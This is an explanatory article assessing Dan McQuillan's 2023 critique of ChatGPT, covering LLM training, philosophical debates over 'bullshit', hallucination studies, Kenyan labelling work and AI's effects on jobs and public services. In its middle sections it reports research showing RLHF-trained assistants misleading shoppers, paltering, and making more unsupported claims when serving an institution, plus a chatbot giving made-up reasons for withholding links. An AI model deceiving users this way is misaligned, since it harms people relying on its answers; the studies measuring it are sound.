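# Dan McQuillan's critique of ChatGPT as a "bullshit generator waging class war"

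## What McQuillan argued in February 2023

In February 2023 Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, published a short essay against ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had launched on 30 November 2022. It appeared on his blog as *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it* (2023) and in the online magazine Vice as "ChatGPT is a bullshit generator waging class war". McQuillan argues that ChatGPT produces plausible text without regard for whether it is true, and that employers and governments want it anyway because it helps them weaken workers and cut public services. He concludes that people should refuse the technology instead of adapting to it.

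### The author and the moment

McQuillan has a degree from Oxford and a doctorate in experimental particle physics from Imperial College London, according to *Resisting AI*, Goldsmiths' notice of his book. According to his Goldsmiths staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*, he then worked with people with learning disabilities and mental health problems, built websites with asylum seekers, led a citizen science project in Kosovo, and held digital posts at Amnesty International and in the NHS, Britain's public health service. *Dan McQuillan*, a biography on the site of the Berlin arts festival transmediale, lists his Amnesty post as director of e-communications. When he wrote the essay, he was Lecturer in Creative and Social Computing. The announcement of a March 2026 talk, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum* (2026), lists him as Senior Lecturer in Critical AI.

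McQuillan had been writing about algorithms and state power well before chatbots became news. He published the papers "Algorithmic States of Exception" in 2015 and "People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning" in 2018. In 2022 Bristol University Press published his book *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, in which he argues that AI is harmful by nature. The book is mostly about software that sorts people, such as a predictive algorithm that scores benefit claimants for their risk of fraud. In a 2023 "AI interview" with the trade magazine *Computer Weekly*, he called AI a "mode of allocation" that finds "statistically refined ways to divide an ever smaller pie".

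ChatGPT was a little over two months old when the essay appeared, and Google announced a rival, Bard, the same week. *Accused* (2023), a study of students whose teachers suspected them of using the chatbot, quotes a New York Times headline that ChatGPT had "kicked off an AI arms race". Universities worried largely about cheating. A student had publicised a detector, GPTZero, in early January, and on 17 February the history blog ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) reported that its author had already received assignments written by ChatGPT. McQuillan writes about why institutions would pay for such a tool and does not discuss cheating.

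### How the system works

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program inside ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns each word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat", a model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.2 incurs a penalty of about 1.6, and one that gave it 0.5 incurs about 0.7.

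As training lowers the average penalty over a vast body of text, the model learns grammar, style and many facts, since facts also help to predict words. But the penalty depends only on what the text contains, so predicting a falsehood that people often write can lower the penalty as much as predicting a truth. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Legal and ethical considerations regarding the use of ChatGPT in education* (2023) describes this as "successively predicting words from other words".

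McQuillan's own description is close to this, but he mistakenly says the models fill in a blank in a sentence. Google trained an earlier model, BERT, that way. The GPT models behind ChatGPT predict only what comes next, though his argument doesn't depend on the difference.

A model with this training alone continues whatever text it receives, including abuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a further training stage that makes its answers more like those people prefer. Human raters compare several answers to the same prompt and rank them. The developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the LLM's parameters so that the second model scores its answers higher. McQuillan calls this "a monitoring system" meant to keep output relevant and non-toxic. RLHF changes the model itself during training, though his phrase suggests an external filter. It also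 rewards whatever raters like, and truth is only part of what they like. *The Polite Liar* (2025) cites the scholars Munn, Magee and Arora, who wrote in 2023 that RLHF "synthesizes veracity" out of users' preferences.

### The versions of the essay and its first readers

The blog post is dated 6 February 2023, and Vice published the piece under a harsher title the same month. On 10 February, McQuillan (2023) published an edited version on Transforming Society, his book publisher's blog. Iffy Books, a bookshop in Philadelphia, later turned the original post into a printable pamphlet. Iffy Books' *Zines* lists the pamphlet under 2023 and invites readers to print, share, modify or sell its zines.

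Most of the text is the same in the blog post and the edited version on Transforming Society. The edited version has a new introduction that mentions Bard, and it omits a jibe that anxious coverage by journalists and academics gives OpenAI free publicity. It also omits the essay's one worked example of bad reasoning. In the blog post, McQuillan says that ChatGPT is good at 24 × 18 but poor at 23 × 18 because its apparent reasoning follows how often things occur together in the training text. In the edited version, he says only that its reasoning is "shallow".

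The edited version makes one addition that matters more than its cuts. It says that by making LLMs normal, ChatGPT and Bard "are guaranteeing their harmful downstream application in health, education and welfare". This is McQuillan's most explicit forecast about public services, and it appears in neither the blog post nor the Vice text. Readers who know only the Vice text see a general charge about austerity, with no named services to check it against.

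Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, quoted McQuillan's line about technologies "good enough to replace human workers" in a note titled *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it*. In *It's Not Time to Chat with AI, But to Resist it* (2023), dated the same day as the post, the magazine HOLO quoted the passage that compares the chatbot with an egoist. Over the rest of the year, McQuillan appeared on the podcasts Tech Won't Save Us, Trashfuture and Machine Learning Street Talk, and submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models.

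### The argument in seven claims

The essay moves fast and does not number its steps. Laid out in order, they are these.

1. The model guesses plausible words and knows nothing. When a sentence from ChatGPT makes sense, McQuillan writes, the guess was good enough to pass the reader's own "sense-making filter". He calls the output bullshit, which is close to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of the word for speech produced without regard for truth, though the essay does not mention Frankfurt. His evidence is the training method, the lopsided arithmetic, and two limits of the product as it then stood: ChatGPT could not discuss the latest Russian attacks on Ukraine, and it could not cite its sources. These are factual matters. The further step, that such a system "has no idea about anything at all", is a philosophical inference from them.

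2. Better models do more harm. As the text grows more plausible, hallucinations (false or invented statements presented as fact) become harder to spot, and people trust the system more. RLHF makes only for "a better brand of bullshit", with the ravings of the raw internet still underneath. This is a prediction, and it depends on two quantities of which McQuillan discusses one. Suppose a model errs in 20 answers out of 100 and readers catch 18 of the errors, so that two slip through. If a better model errs in ten and readers catch five, five slip through and he is right. If it errs only once, at most one can. He calls hallucinations inevitable but does not say whether they will become rarer.

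3. The product rests on badly paid hidden labour. The essay cites outsourced workers in Kenya who tagged obscene material for about $2 an hour. What those workers did and earned is a matter of record. McQuillan generalises from it: "any real world system" will need insecure "ghost work" to stay plausible, however much its makers boast that LLMs train themselves.

4. Institutions want systems that are good enough to replace workers "or, more importantly, to precaritise them", that is, to make their work less secure, worse paid or easier to replace. Here the essay turns from the machine to its buyers. McQuillan calls ChatGPT one more round in a class war that has gone on since the industrial revolution, and he mocks commentators who expect it to cut "staff workloads" when they should expect it to cut staff. The claim is political, and partly about motive, which makes it hard to test directly.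 Its consequences for jobs and pay are easier to observe.

5. The result is automated austerity. Contemporary AI, in McQuillan's words, is "an assemblage for automatising administrative violence and amplifying austerity", austerity being sustained cuts to public spending. His picture of such violence comes earlier in the essay, where officials kick in a single mother's front door because a predictive algorithm has marked her as a probable fraudster. That algorithm scores people and writes no prose. McQuillan gets from one kind of system to the other by warning against trust in "any form of machine learning". The claim is a political description of AI in general, and it becomes a forecast about chatbots only with the sentence added on Transforming Society.

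6. Belief in artificial general intelligence continues older hierarchies of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the human-like, all-purpose kind that OpenAI says it exists to build. McQuillan ties the idea to the ranking of minds that served empire and colonialism, and he ties Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for it to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Longtermists, he says, count the present vulnerability of millions as nothing beside a future "space-faring super race". This is a claim about the history of ideas, with a political charge on top. It also ends in the essay's most extreme forecast, that AI is "firmly on the path of eugenicist solutions to social problems". He has kept to the theme: Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary* reports his part in a film that traces AI to eugenic thinkers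 at the turn of the twentieth century.

7. The right response is refusal. McQuillan rejects what he calls AI Realism, the belief that AI is here to stay and that people can only adapt to it. He wants commentators to stop balancing harms against AI's "alleged potential for good", asks whether the energy the models burn is justifiable, and proposes people's councils and technology that starts from what communities need. This is a recommendation, so evidence alone cannot settle it. It does lean on a factual premise, that the benefits of AI are "still speculative while the harms have been empirically demonstrated", and that premise describes early 2023.

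Some of McQuillan's claims could be true even if others are false. An employer could use ChatGPT to undercut staff whether or not the model understands anything, and a model that never made errors would replace them more effectively. Someone could therefore reject his account of the technology and still accept his account of how its buyers will use it. For the austerity claim to hold, officials would also have to use these systems on claimants, patients and pupils, and then either tolerate the errors or fail to notice them. Refusal is a reasonable conclusion only if most of the harms are real and nobody can get the benefits without them.

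McQuillan's blog post cites *Resisting AI* in support of its three broadest claims, which concern austerity, people's councils, and AGI and the hierarchy of intelligence. But the book came out before ChatGPT and examines classification, with LLMs only peripheral to it. McQuillan told Computer Weekly that whatever AI is applied to, "it draws decision boundaries", and so determines "who is a risk and who isn't a risk". A fraud-scoring system plainly does that to a claimant, but a chatbot drafting a letter does so only if an institution uses its output to decide a case. McQuillan assumes that institutions will use chatbots this way, and that his argument about scoring systems then applies fully to chatbots.

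## The claim that ChatGPT produces plausible text without regard for truth

McQuillan calls ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" and presents this as a technical description. The technical sense comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1986 essay "On Bullshit" distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that the bullshitter hides the fact that whether he is speaking the truth is "of no central interest" to him. A true sentence can still be bullshit under this definition, so ChatGPT's error rate can't settle the charge by itself, although it matters a great deal to the harm McQuillan expects.

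McQuillan was not the first to make the comparison. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, list half a dozen earlier and later versions of it. In the title of one, a post of 6 December 2022, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call ChatGPT a bullshit generator but add that it can still be "amazingly useful". They disagree with McQuillan about its usefulness. Indifference to truth does little damage where the user can easily check the answer, as in debugging, or where truth is beside the point, as in fiction. Translation is a less obvious case. Many web pages exist in more than one language, so the training text contains a source of truth even though nobody labelled it as one.

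### Whether a program can bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defended the label. They divided Frankfurt's concept into soft bullshit, which is speech produced with indifference to its truth, and hard bullshit, which is also intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because a program with no attitudes has no attitude towards truth. They left more open whether it also produces hard bullshit, which depends on whether a program's design can amount to an intention.

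Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, thinks this is hasty. Frankfurt's bullshitter is someone who says things, and if ChatGPT has no mind, it is not a speaker. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can spell "hi" by chance, but nobody has said anything, so nobody has bullshitted. Taken strictly, the premise that ChatGPT has no mind, which is used to show that it is indifferent to truth, also excludes it from Frankfurt's definition.

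Fisher defines bullshit by how a statement is produced, without requiring a speaker. In her weaker sense, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a statement that no part of the system has first assessed for truth. This definition can apply to ChatGPT without assuming that it has a mind, but whether a particular system bullshits depends on how it works. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, and it produced a cheerful account of the accident that mentioned photographers. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of any such incident. One prompt tried twice is weak evidence, and Fisher does not claim to know what OpenAI had changed. She concludes that language models can bullshit but need not do so if developers build in suitable checks.

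Magnus and colleagues reach a similar position by a different argument. They doubt that chatbots can assert anything, but they accept for the sake of argument that readers can usefully treat the output as assertion, much as people use "Orion's belt" to find a patch of sky without believing in the hunter. They think "bullshit" is an apt word for such statements. They hesitate to apply it to chatbots' frequent apologies, because an apology is neither true nor false and so cannot be produced with indifference to its truth.

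A third option is to set attitudes aside. Jeremy Wyatt, in slides for a talk, takes up David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan's 2025 criticism that an account of machine bullshit should look at the quality of the output. This approach suits McQuillan's purposes better than Frankfurt's does, since McQuillan cares about the text's effects once an institution uses it. But he infers bullshit from the training method, an inference that would hold for every model built that way. Under the output-based approach, someone would have to examine the output for each model and task.

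### Whether the model has "no idea about anything"

McQuillan's stronger claim is that the model "has no idea about anything at all". Frankfurt's definition of bullshit does not require such ignorance, since a human bullshitter may know the truth and ignore it. Researchers can test whether a model does the same.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a Bullshit Index for the purpose. They put a statement to a model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability, p, that the model gives to its being true. They treat p as the model's internal belief. Then they record what the model tells the user, y, which is 1 if it presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The index is

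BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model presented as true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it presented as false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it presented as true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1. If it presents the first pair as true and the second as false, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it presents one statement from each pair as true and the other as false, the average probability is the same for both groups, so r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that systematically asserted the opposite of its beliefs would have an r of −1 and also an index of 0, which matches Frankfurt's point that a liar's statements follow the truth closely, but in reverse.

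In the main experiment, models acted as shopping assistants with private information about three products, and the user wanted a certain feature, such as a particular kind of screen. Liang and colleagues compared Meta's small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature, one of the models described the product as having it in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was absent, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The models' internal estimates had not worsened correspondingly, but their statements to the user matched those estimates less closely.

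This is good evidence for McQuillan's remark that RLHF yields "a better brand of bullshit", at least when developers train for customer satisfaction. But the same result counts against his claim that ChatGPT has "no idea about anything at all", because the index makes sense only if the model contains something that its statements can fail to reflect.

Research on what happens inside the models points to the same conclusion. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows, and others required a document that was missing. Before each model began its reply, the researchers subtracted the score of its most likely opening for a response such as "I don't know" from the score of its most likely opening for a real answer. A positive result means that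 the model is about to answer.

This margin correctly ranked one answerable and one unanswerable question, chosen at random, 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers traced this to a small share of the models' components, typically about 5%. Those in earlier layers push towards an answer, and those in later layers counteract this, often too weakly. A small add-on program that read these components made the right choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did alone.

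Nguyen and colleagues therefore call hallucination a failure of control rather than knowledge. That is a bit strong as a general claim, since a model can also be wrong because its training text was wrong or lacked the answer, and the ten models were small. But a system with no information about what it can answer would not produce this pattern. If McQuillan means that nothing in the model distinguishes what it can answer from what it can't, his claim is false. He may instead mean that the model has no conscious understanding, which measurements of this kind can't test.

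### The arithmetic example

The essay's only evidence about reasoning is two multiplication problems. The first, 24 × 18, is 432, and the second, 23 × 18, is 18 less, or 414. Anyone who can multiply and has the first answer can get the second by subtraction, so a program that gets only the first right is probably not following a general method.

The pair very likely comes from a 2022 paper by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues. They tested GPT-J, an open model smaller than the one behind ChatGPT, and found that it did better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in its training text. McQuillan applied the finding to ChatGPT, which did not yet exist when the paper was published. The finding was a reasonable description of how models of that generation handled arithmetic, but McQuillan treated it as a description of the nature of such models.

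Developers have since added training on problems with known answers. The model writes out many attempts at each problem, a program marks the results, and the training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. For 23 × 18, only 414 earns a reward, however rarely the number 23 turns up in the training text. *The Polite Liar* argues that under RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the training pushes the model towards true statements as such. The newer training does push the model towards true answers where a program can check them. A program can mark a sum or test a piece of software, but it can't mark an account of why a strike failed or judge whether a letter treats a claimant fairly.

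Models have gone far beyond sums in areas where their answers can be checked. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof, a system that combines a language model with training on checked proofs, had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. People first translated the problems into Lean, a proof-checking language, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in it. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, so it rejects an invalid proof however plausible it looks. A new proof that passes is not a guess based on how often words occur together, and McQuillan's word "shallow" no longer describes what these systems can do in mathematics.

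His method of changing a question slightly to see whether the answer is still correct has held up better than his result. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used a similar method on a larger scale. The researchers changed the names and numbers in school word problems but kept the method of solution the same. The models' accuracy generally fell when only the numbers changed, and it fell much further when the researchers added a remark that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. Those models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the drop, but a correct answer from one of them was weak evidence that it would answer a similar question correctly.

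Two of the essay's other examples are out of date, because chatbots can now search the web to discuss this week's news and link to their sources. Neither ability guarantees a good answer. Magnus and colleagues describe an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked the search company DuckDuckGo's chatbot why it would not provide links. It replied that links might breach copyright or look like an endorsement. When the user objected, it withdrew both reasons and apologised.

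### Whether better models do more harm

McQuillan's forecast about better models turns on how often they err and how often readers notice, but also on how much people use them:

undetected errors = answers × error rate × share of errors that readers miss.

McQuillan's prediction can come true through growth in use alone, even if every answer is more reliable than before. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 10% of them are wrong, and readers miss 40% of the errors, which leaves 40 undetected. A better model is wrong 4% of the time, but its errors are so well written that readers miss 80% of them, which leaves 32. The better model does slightly less harm per answer, even though readers miss errors twice as often. If people then use it three times as much because it is better, the total rises to 96 undetected errors. This calculation also treats all errors as equal, which they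 are not.

Software offers an unusually clear measure of the error rate. Programmers install packages by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the prompts from a 2024 study, then checked the package names in nearly 200,000 responses against the public registries.

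| Models | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| Best single model in the 2024 study | 3.59% |
| Average of commercial models in the 2024 study | 5.2% |
| Average of open models in the 2024 study | 21.7% |
| Five newer models, lowest to highest | 3.63% to 5.02% |

The commercial models' error rates had hardly changed. The one open model in the newer group, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had caught up, with an error rate of 4.80%. This supports McQuillan's view that hallucinations persist, with some reservations. Three of the five models ran with little or no extended reasoning, and all five are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Hallucinations are also difficult to count. An earlier version of the study listed 26 names as inventions of all five models, but those names belonged to correct code.

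Most of these mistakes come to light at installation, because the installer can't find a package that doesn't exist. But the small share that go undetected can cause most of the damage. An attacker can register an invented name, fill the package with malicious code and wait for a model to recommend it. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

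*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is closer to what a member of the public would encounter when asking ordinary factual questions. Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff scored the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

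Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive civic topics. But some presented old rules or figures as current, and several applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations. Full Fact also found that the chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently. A reader is unlikely to notice that a rule is a year out of date or applies only in Scotland, for example, and somebody who needs to know what support they are entitled to is also badly placed to check.

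McQuillan cares most about the share of errors that people miss, which also has the least direct evidence. The shopping experiment gives him some support. After RLHF, more than 80% of the assistant's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, did nearly twice as much harm to the quality of their choices. For example, an assistant palters when it praises an investment fund's past returns and leaves out the risk. A count of hallucinations would miss this because nothing the assistant said is false.

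People also disagree about which answers are misleading, so they are unlikely to filter them out reliably. Liang and colleagues asked 1,500 participants in two studies to identify paltering, vague qualifiers, empty rhetoric and unsupported claims. Agreement between participants was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The wording of answers makes this worse. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that gives 50 answers with an internal confidence of 70% and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers as plain fact, the reader can't tell which 15 to doubt. Better calibration helps users only if the answers express the model's uncertainty.

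So "more harmful the more optimised" is too simple, because it leaves out what the developers optimise for. Training for a customer's immediate satisfaction made the shopping assistants more misleading, while training on answers that a program can check rewards correctness. Commercial chatbots go through both kinds of training, and the companies decide the balance between them.

The buyer's instructions also affect how often a model uses misleading language. Liang and colleagues told several models from 2024 and early 2025 to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests. All four kinds of misleading language became more common. In OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of responses with unsupported claims rose by more than 26 percentage points without any retraining.

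## The claim that ChatGPT degrades work and public services

The second half of McQuillan's argument concerns what employers and governments do with ChatGPT. By "class war" he means that the people who buy the technology gain at the expense of those who work for them or depend on their services. A manager who wants a smaller wage bill, a minister who has promised savings and a software company that needs customers can together shift money and power away from workers without conspiring, just by following their own interests.

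### Why "good enough" may be enough

McQuillan calls ChatGPT a bullshit generator, but he argues that it can threaten people who do useful work without doing that work well. In *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025), an article for Computer Weekly, he predicts more insecure outsourced work "not because AI can actually replace jobs" but because its "shoddy emulations" help managers strip away employment protections. He made the same point in a late 2023 post on "algorithmic Thatcherism". Belshaw's *A vector for deciding who is disposable* quotes the post at length, including his forecast that employers will use AI's poor imitation of real tasks "as an excuse to trim their workforce".

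This makes economic sense wherever somebody else pays for the mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a benefits office spends £5 of staff time on each letter, and a chatbot can write one for 10p but gets one in ten wrong. Each bad letter costs the office £10 in complaints and the claimant £100. The chatbot then costs the office an average of £1.10 a letter, a saving of £3.90. But it also costs claimants an average of £10 a letter, so the office and its claimants together are £6.10 worse off.

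Even a chatbot that nobody installs can weaken workers' bargaining power, because a worker who believes that her manager could replace her with it may accept lower pay or a worse contract. The threat weakens if employers try the software and have to hire people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality and that Klarna was recruiting people again, in an "Uber type of setup". Both the failed replacement and the terms of the new jobs fit McQuillan's account, though Klarna is only one company.

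The "good enough" argument can explain almost anything, because if the technology works, employers replace people with it, and if it fails, they use it as an excuse. We can test the argument by asking who gains. Falling pay, less secure contracts or heavier workloads in jobs exposed to LLMs would support it, as would cuts that managers made before anyone had checked whether the software could do the work. Evidence that exposed workers kept their pay and hours, or that public bodies used the time they saved to improve services, would count against it.

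### Ghost work in Kenya

McQuillan's figure of $2 an hour comes from an investigation that Time magazine published in January 2023, the month before his essay. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drew on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company, and about three dozen people in Kenya labelled them. Some passages graphically described child abuse, torture and suicide.

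Most of the workers were junior labellers who took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. Only the senior staff who checked their work could earn as much as $2, so McQuillan's figure is the top of the range. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour. Sama disputed parts of this account. It said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. It also said that labellers read 70 passages a shift, while three workers had said 150 to 250. The word "torture" came from a worker. Sama ended the work eight months early because it was so traumatic.

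McQuillan connects this labour to RLHF, but OpenAI used the Kenyan workers' labels to train a separate detector of toxic text, which it built into ChatGPT. His phrase "a monitoring system" describes that detector better than it describes RLHF.

He also claims that "any real world system" will need insecure ghost work. In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, a later article for Scottish Left Review, he adds that labelling on the necessary scale would not be economically feasible without outsourcing it to the Global South. The Kenyan contracts suggest otherwise. They were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying every worker $10 an hour more would have cost $160,000, and by January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. Labelling has since grown enormously, but developers now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write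 and mark difficult problems, at much higher rates. The systems still depend on human work, but the technology did not require OpenAI and Sama to pay so little for it, which weakens McQuillan's claim about what the technology needs but strengthens his political argument.

Pay in Kenya does not seem to have improved much. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a workforce that often earns just a few dollars a day. One former labeller, Michael Geoffrey Asia, annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then started a second job, in which he played invented characters in sexual chats behind AI companion bots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Workers had already formed the African Content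 Moderators Union in 2023. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* traces the union's formation to conditions at Sama.

Organising has not made the jobs secure. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced the redundancies in April after Meta ended a major contract. In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the company was closing down. Sama blamed lawsuits, but the loss of the Meta contract probably contributed. The work is precarious because a client abroad can end more than a thousand jobs by not renewing an agreement. Labour disputes in Kenya now extend to other outsourcing companies. allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026) reports that a French union and two Kenyan groups have served formal notice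 on the call-centre company Teleperformance over its treatment of Kenyan staff.

### Lost jobs and missing jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of workers to track employment by age group in occupations ranked by how exposed their tasks were to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to that of young workers in less exposed ones. The study allowed for changes at each firm, so a slump at one company could not explain the result.

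By August 2026, the same researchers put the gap at 19% in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. The gap would be 19% if, for example, employment rose by 10% in the comparison group and fell by 11% in the exposed group, so the figure does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. The researchers also found no widespread displacement of workers.

The French central bank found a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and employers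 had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy alone could produce the Canadian pattern.

The largest estimate is the hardest to attribute to AI. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, but technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose sharply, so part of the shortfall would probably exist without AI. Both organisations call AI only a possible cause.

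They also found that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. McQuillan warns of "further staff cuts", but the clearest effect so far is on people trying to get a first job. That still fits his broader argument, since people with fewer openings are less able to refuse bad terms. Reduced hiring is also much less visible than a round of redundancies, and harder for a union to fight.

### Pay, freelance work and longer days

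McQuillan considers precaritisation more important than replacement, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, with little change in pay. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

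This is the best evidence against McQuillan on pay, at least for the first two years. But Danish unions are strong, and he could reasonably reply that he would expect workers with bargaining power to be safe. Workers also gained little. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, and only 3% to 7% of the resulting productivity gains reached them as higher earnings.

Freelancers, who have less protection, did worse. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork before and after ChatGPT's launch. Those in strongly affected occupations, such as writing, got 2% fewer jobs a month than they otherwise would have, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. The larger fall in earnings suggests that the remaining jobs paid less. A record of high-quality work did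 not protect freelancers from these losses.

Other studies found benefits that the essay does not allow for. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and the least skilled improved by 34%, while the most experienced gained little. Customers treated the agents better, and fewer agents quit.

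Even this result could fit McQuillan's critique. The assistant was trained on past conversations and seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents. Agents with two months' experience who used it performed as well as agents with six months' experience who did not. An employer with such a tool has less reason to pay for experience, and may also need fewer beginners if each of them does more. However, the study had no wage data, so it cannot show whether the company used this advantage.

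Some evidence suggests that AI also lengthens the working day. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Wei Jiang and colleagues used American time diaries and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure after ChatGPT's launch. This casts some doubt on the promise that AI will reduce workloads, although some people may choose to work more when each hour is more productive.

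### What the British government did

McQuillan puts "cutting staff workloads" in quotation marks without naming the commentators who expected ChatGPT to do it. The British government later made much the same promise. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted its fifty recommendations. They include increasing computing capacity twentyfold, and trying AI tools in public services and expanding those that work.

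The government argues that teachers, doctors and officials spend too much time on paperwork, and that AI can free some of that time for pupils, patients and the public. *AI can transform the UK*, by Labour Together, a think tank close to the governing party, argues that a government short of money cannot afford to defend the status quo. The policy openly sought savings. Critch and Luke's *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?* lists "ambitious efficiency plans" among the policy's aims, alongside economic growth and a more modern state.

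McQuillan thinks these savings will harm the services. In his article on the plan, he calls it "structural violence" to force AI into schools and hospitals without repairing buildings or paying for more teachers and doctors. He also calls the policy privatisation "by the backdoor", because only the largest technology companies can build the models that services would come to depend on. He had already drawn the comparison with Margaret Thatcher's government in his 2023 post. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Refutes AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism* (2023) quotes his summary: "AI is Thatcherism in computational form." In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) share his concern about dependence on a few companies, but they want wider access and different ownership, which would keep AI in use.

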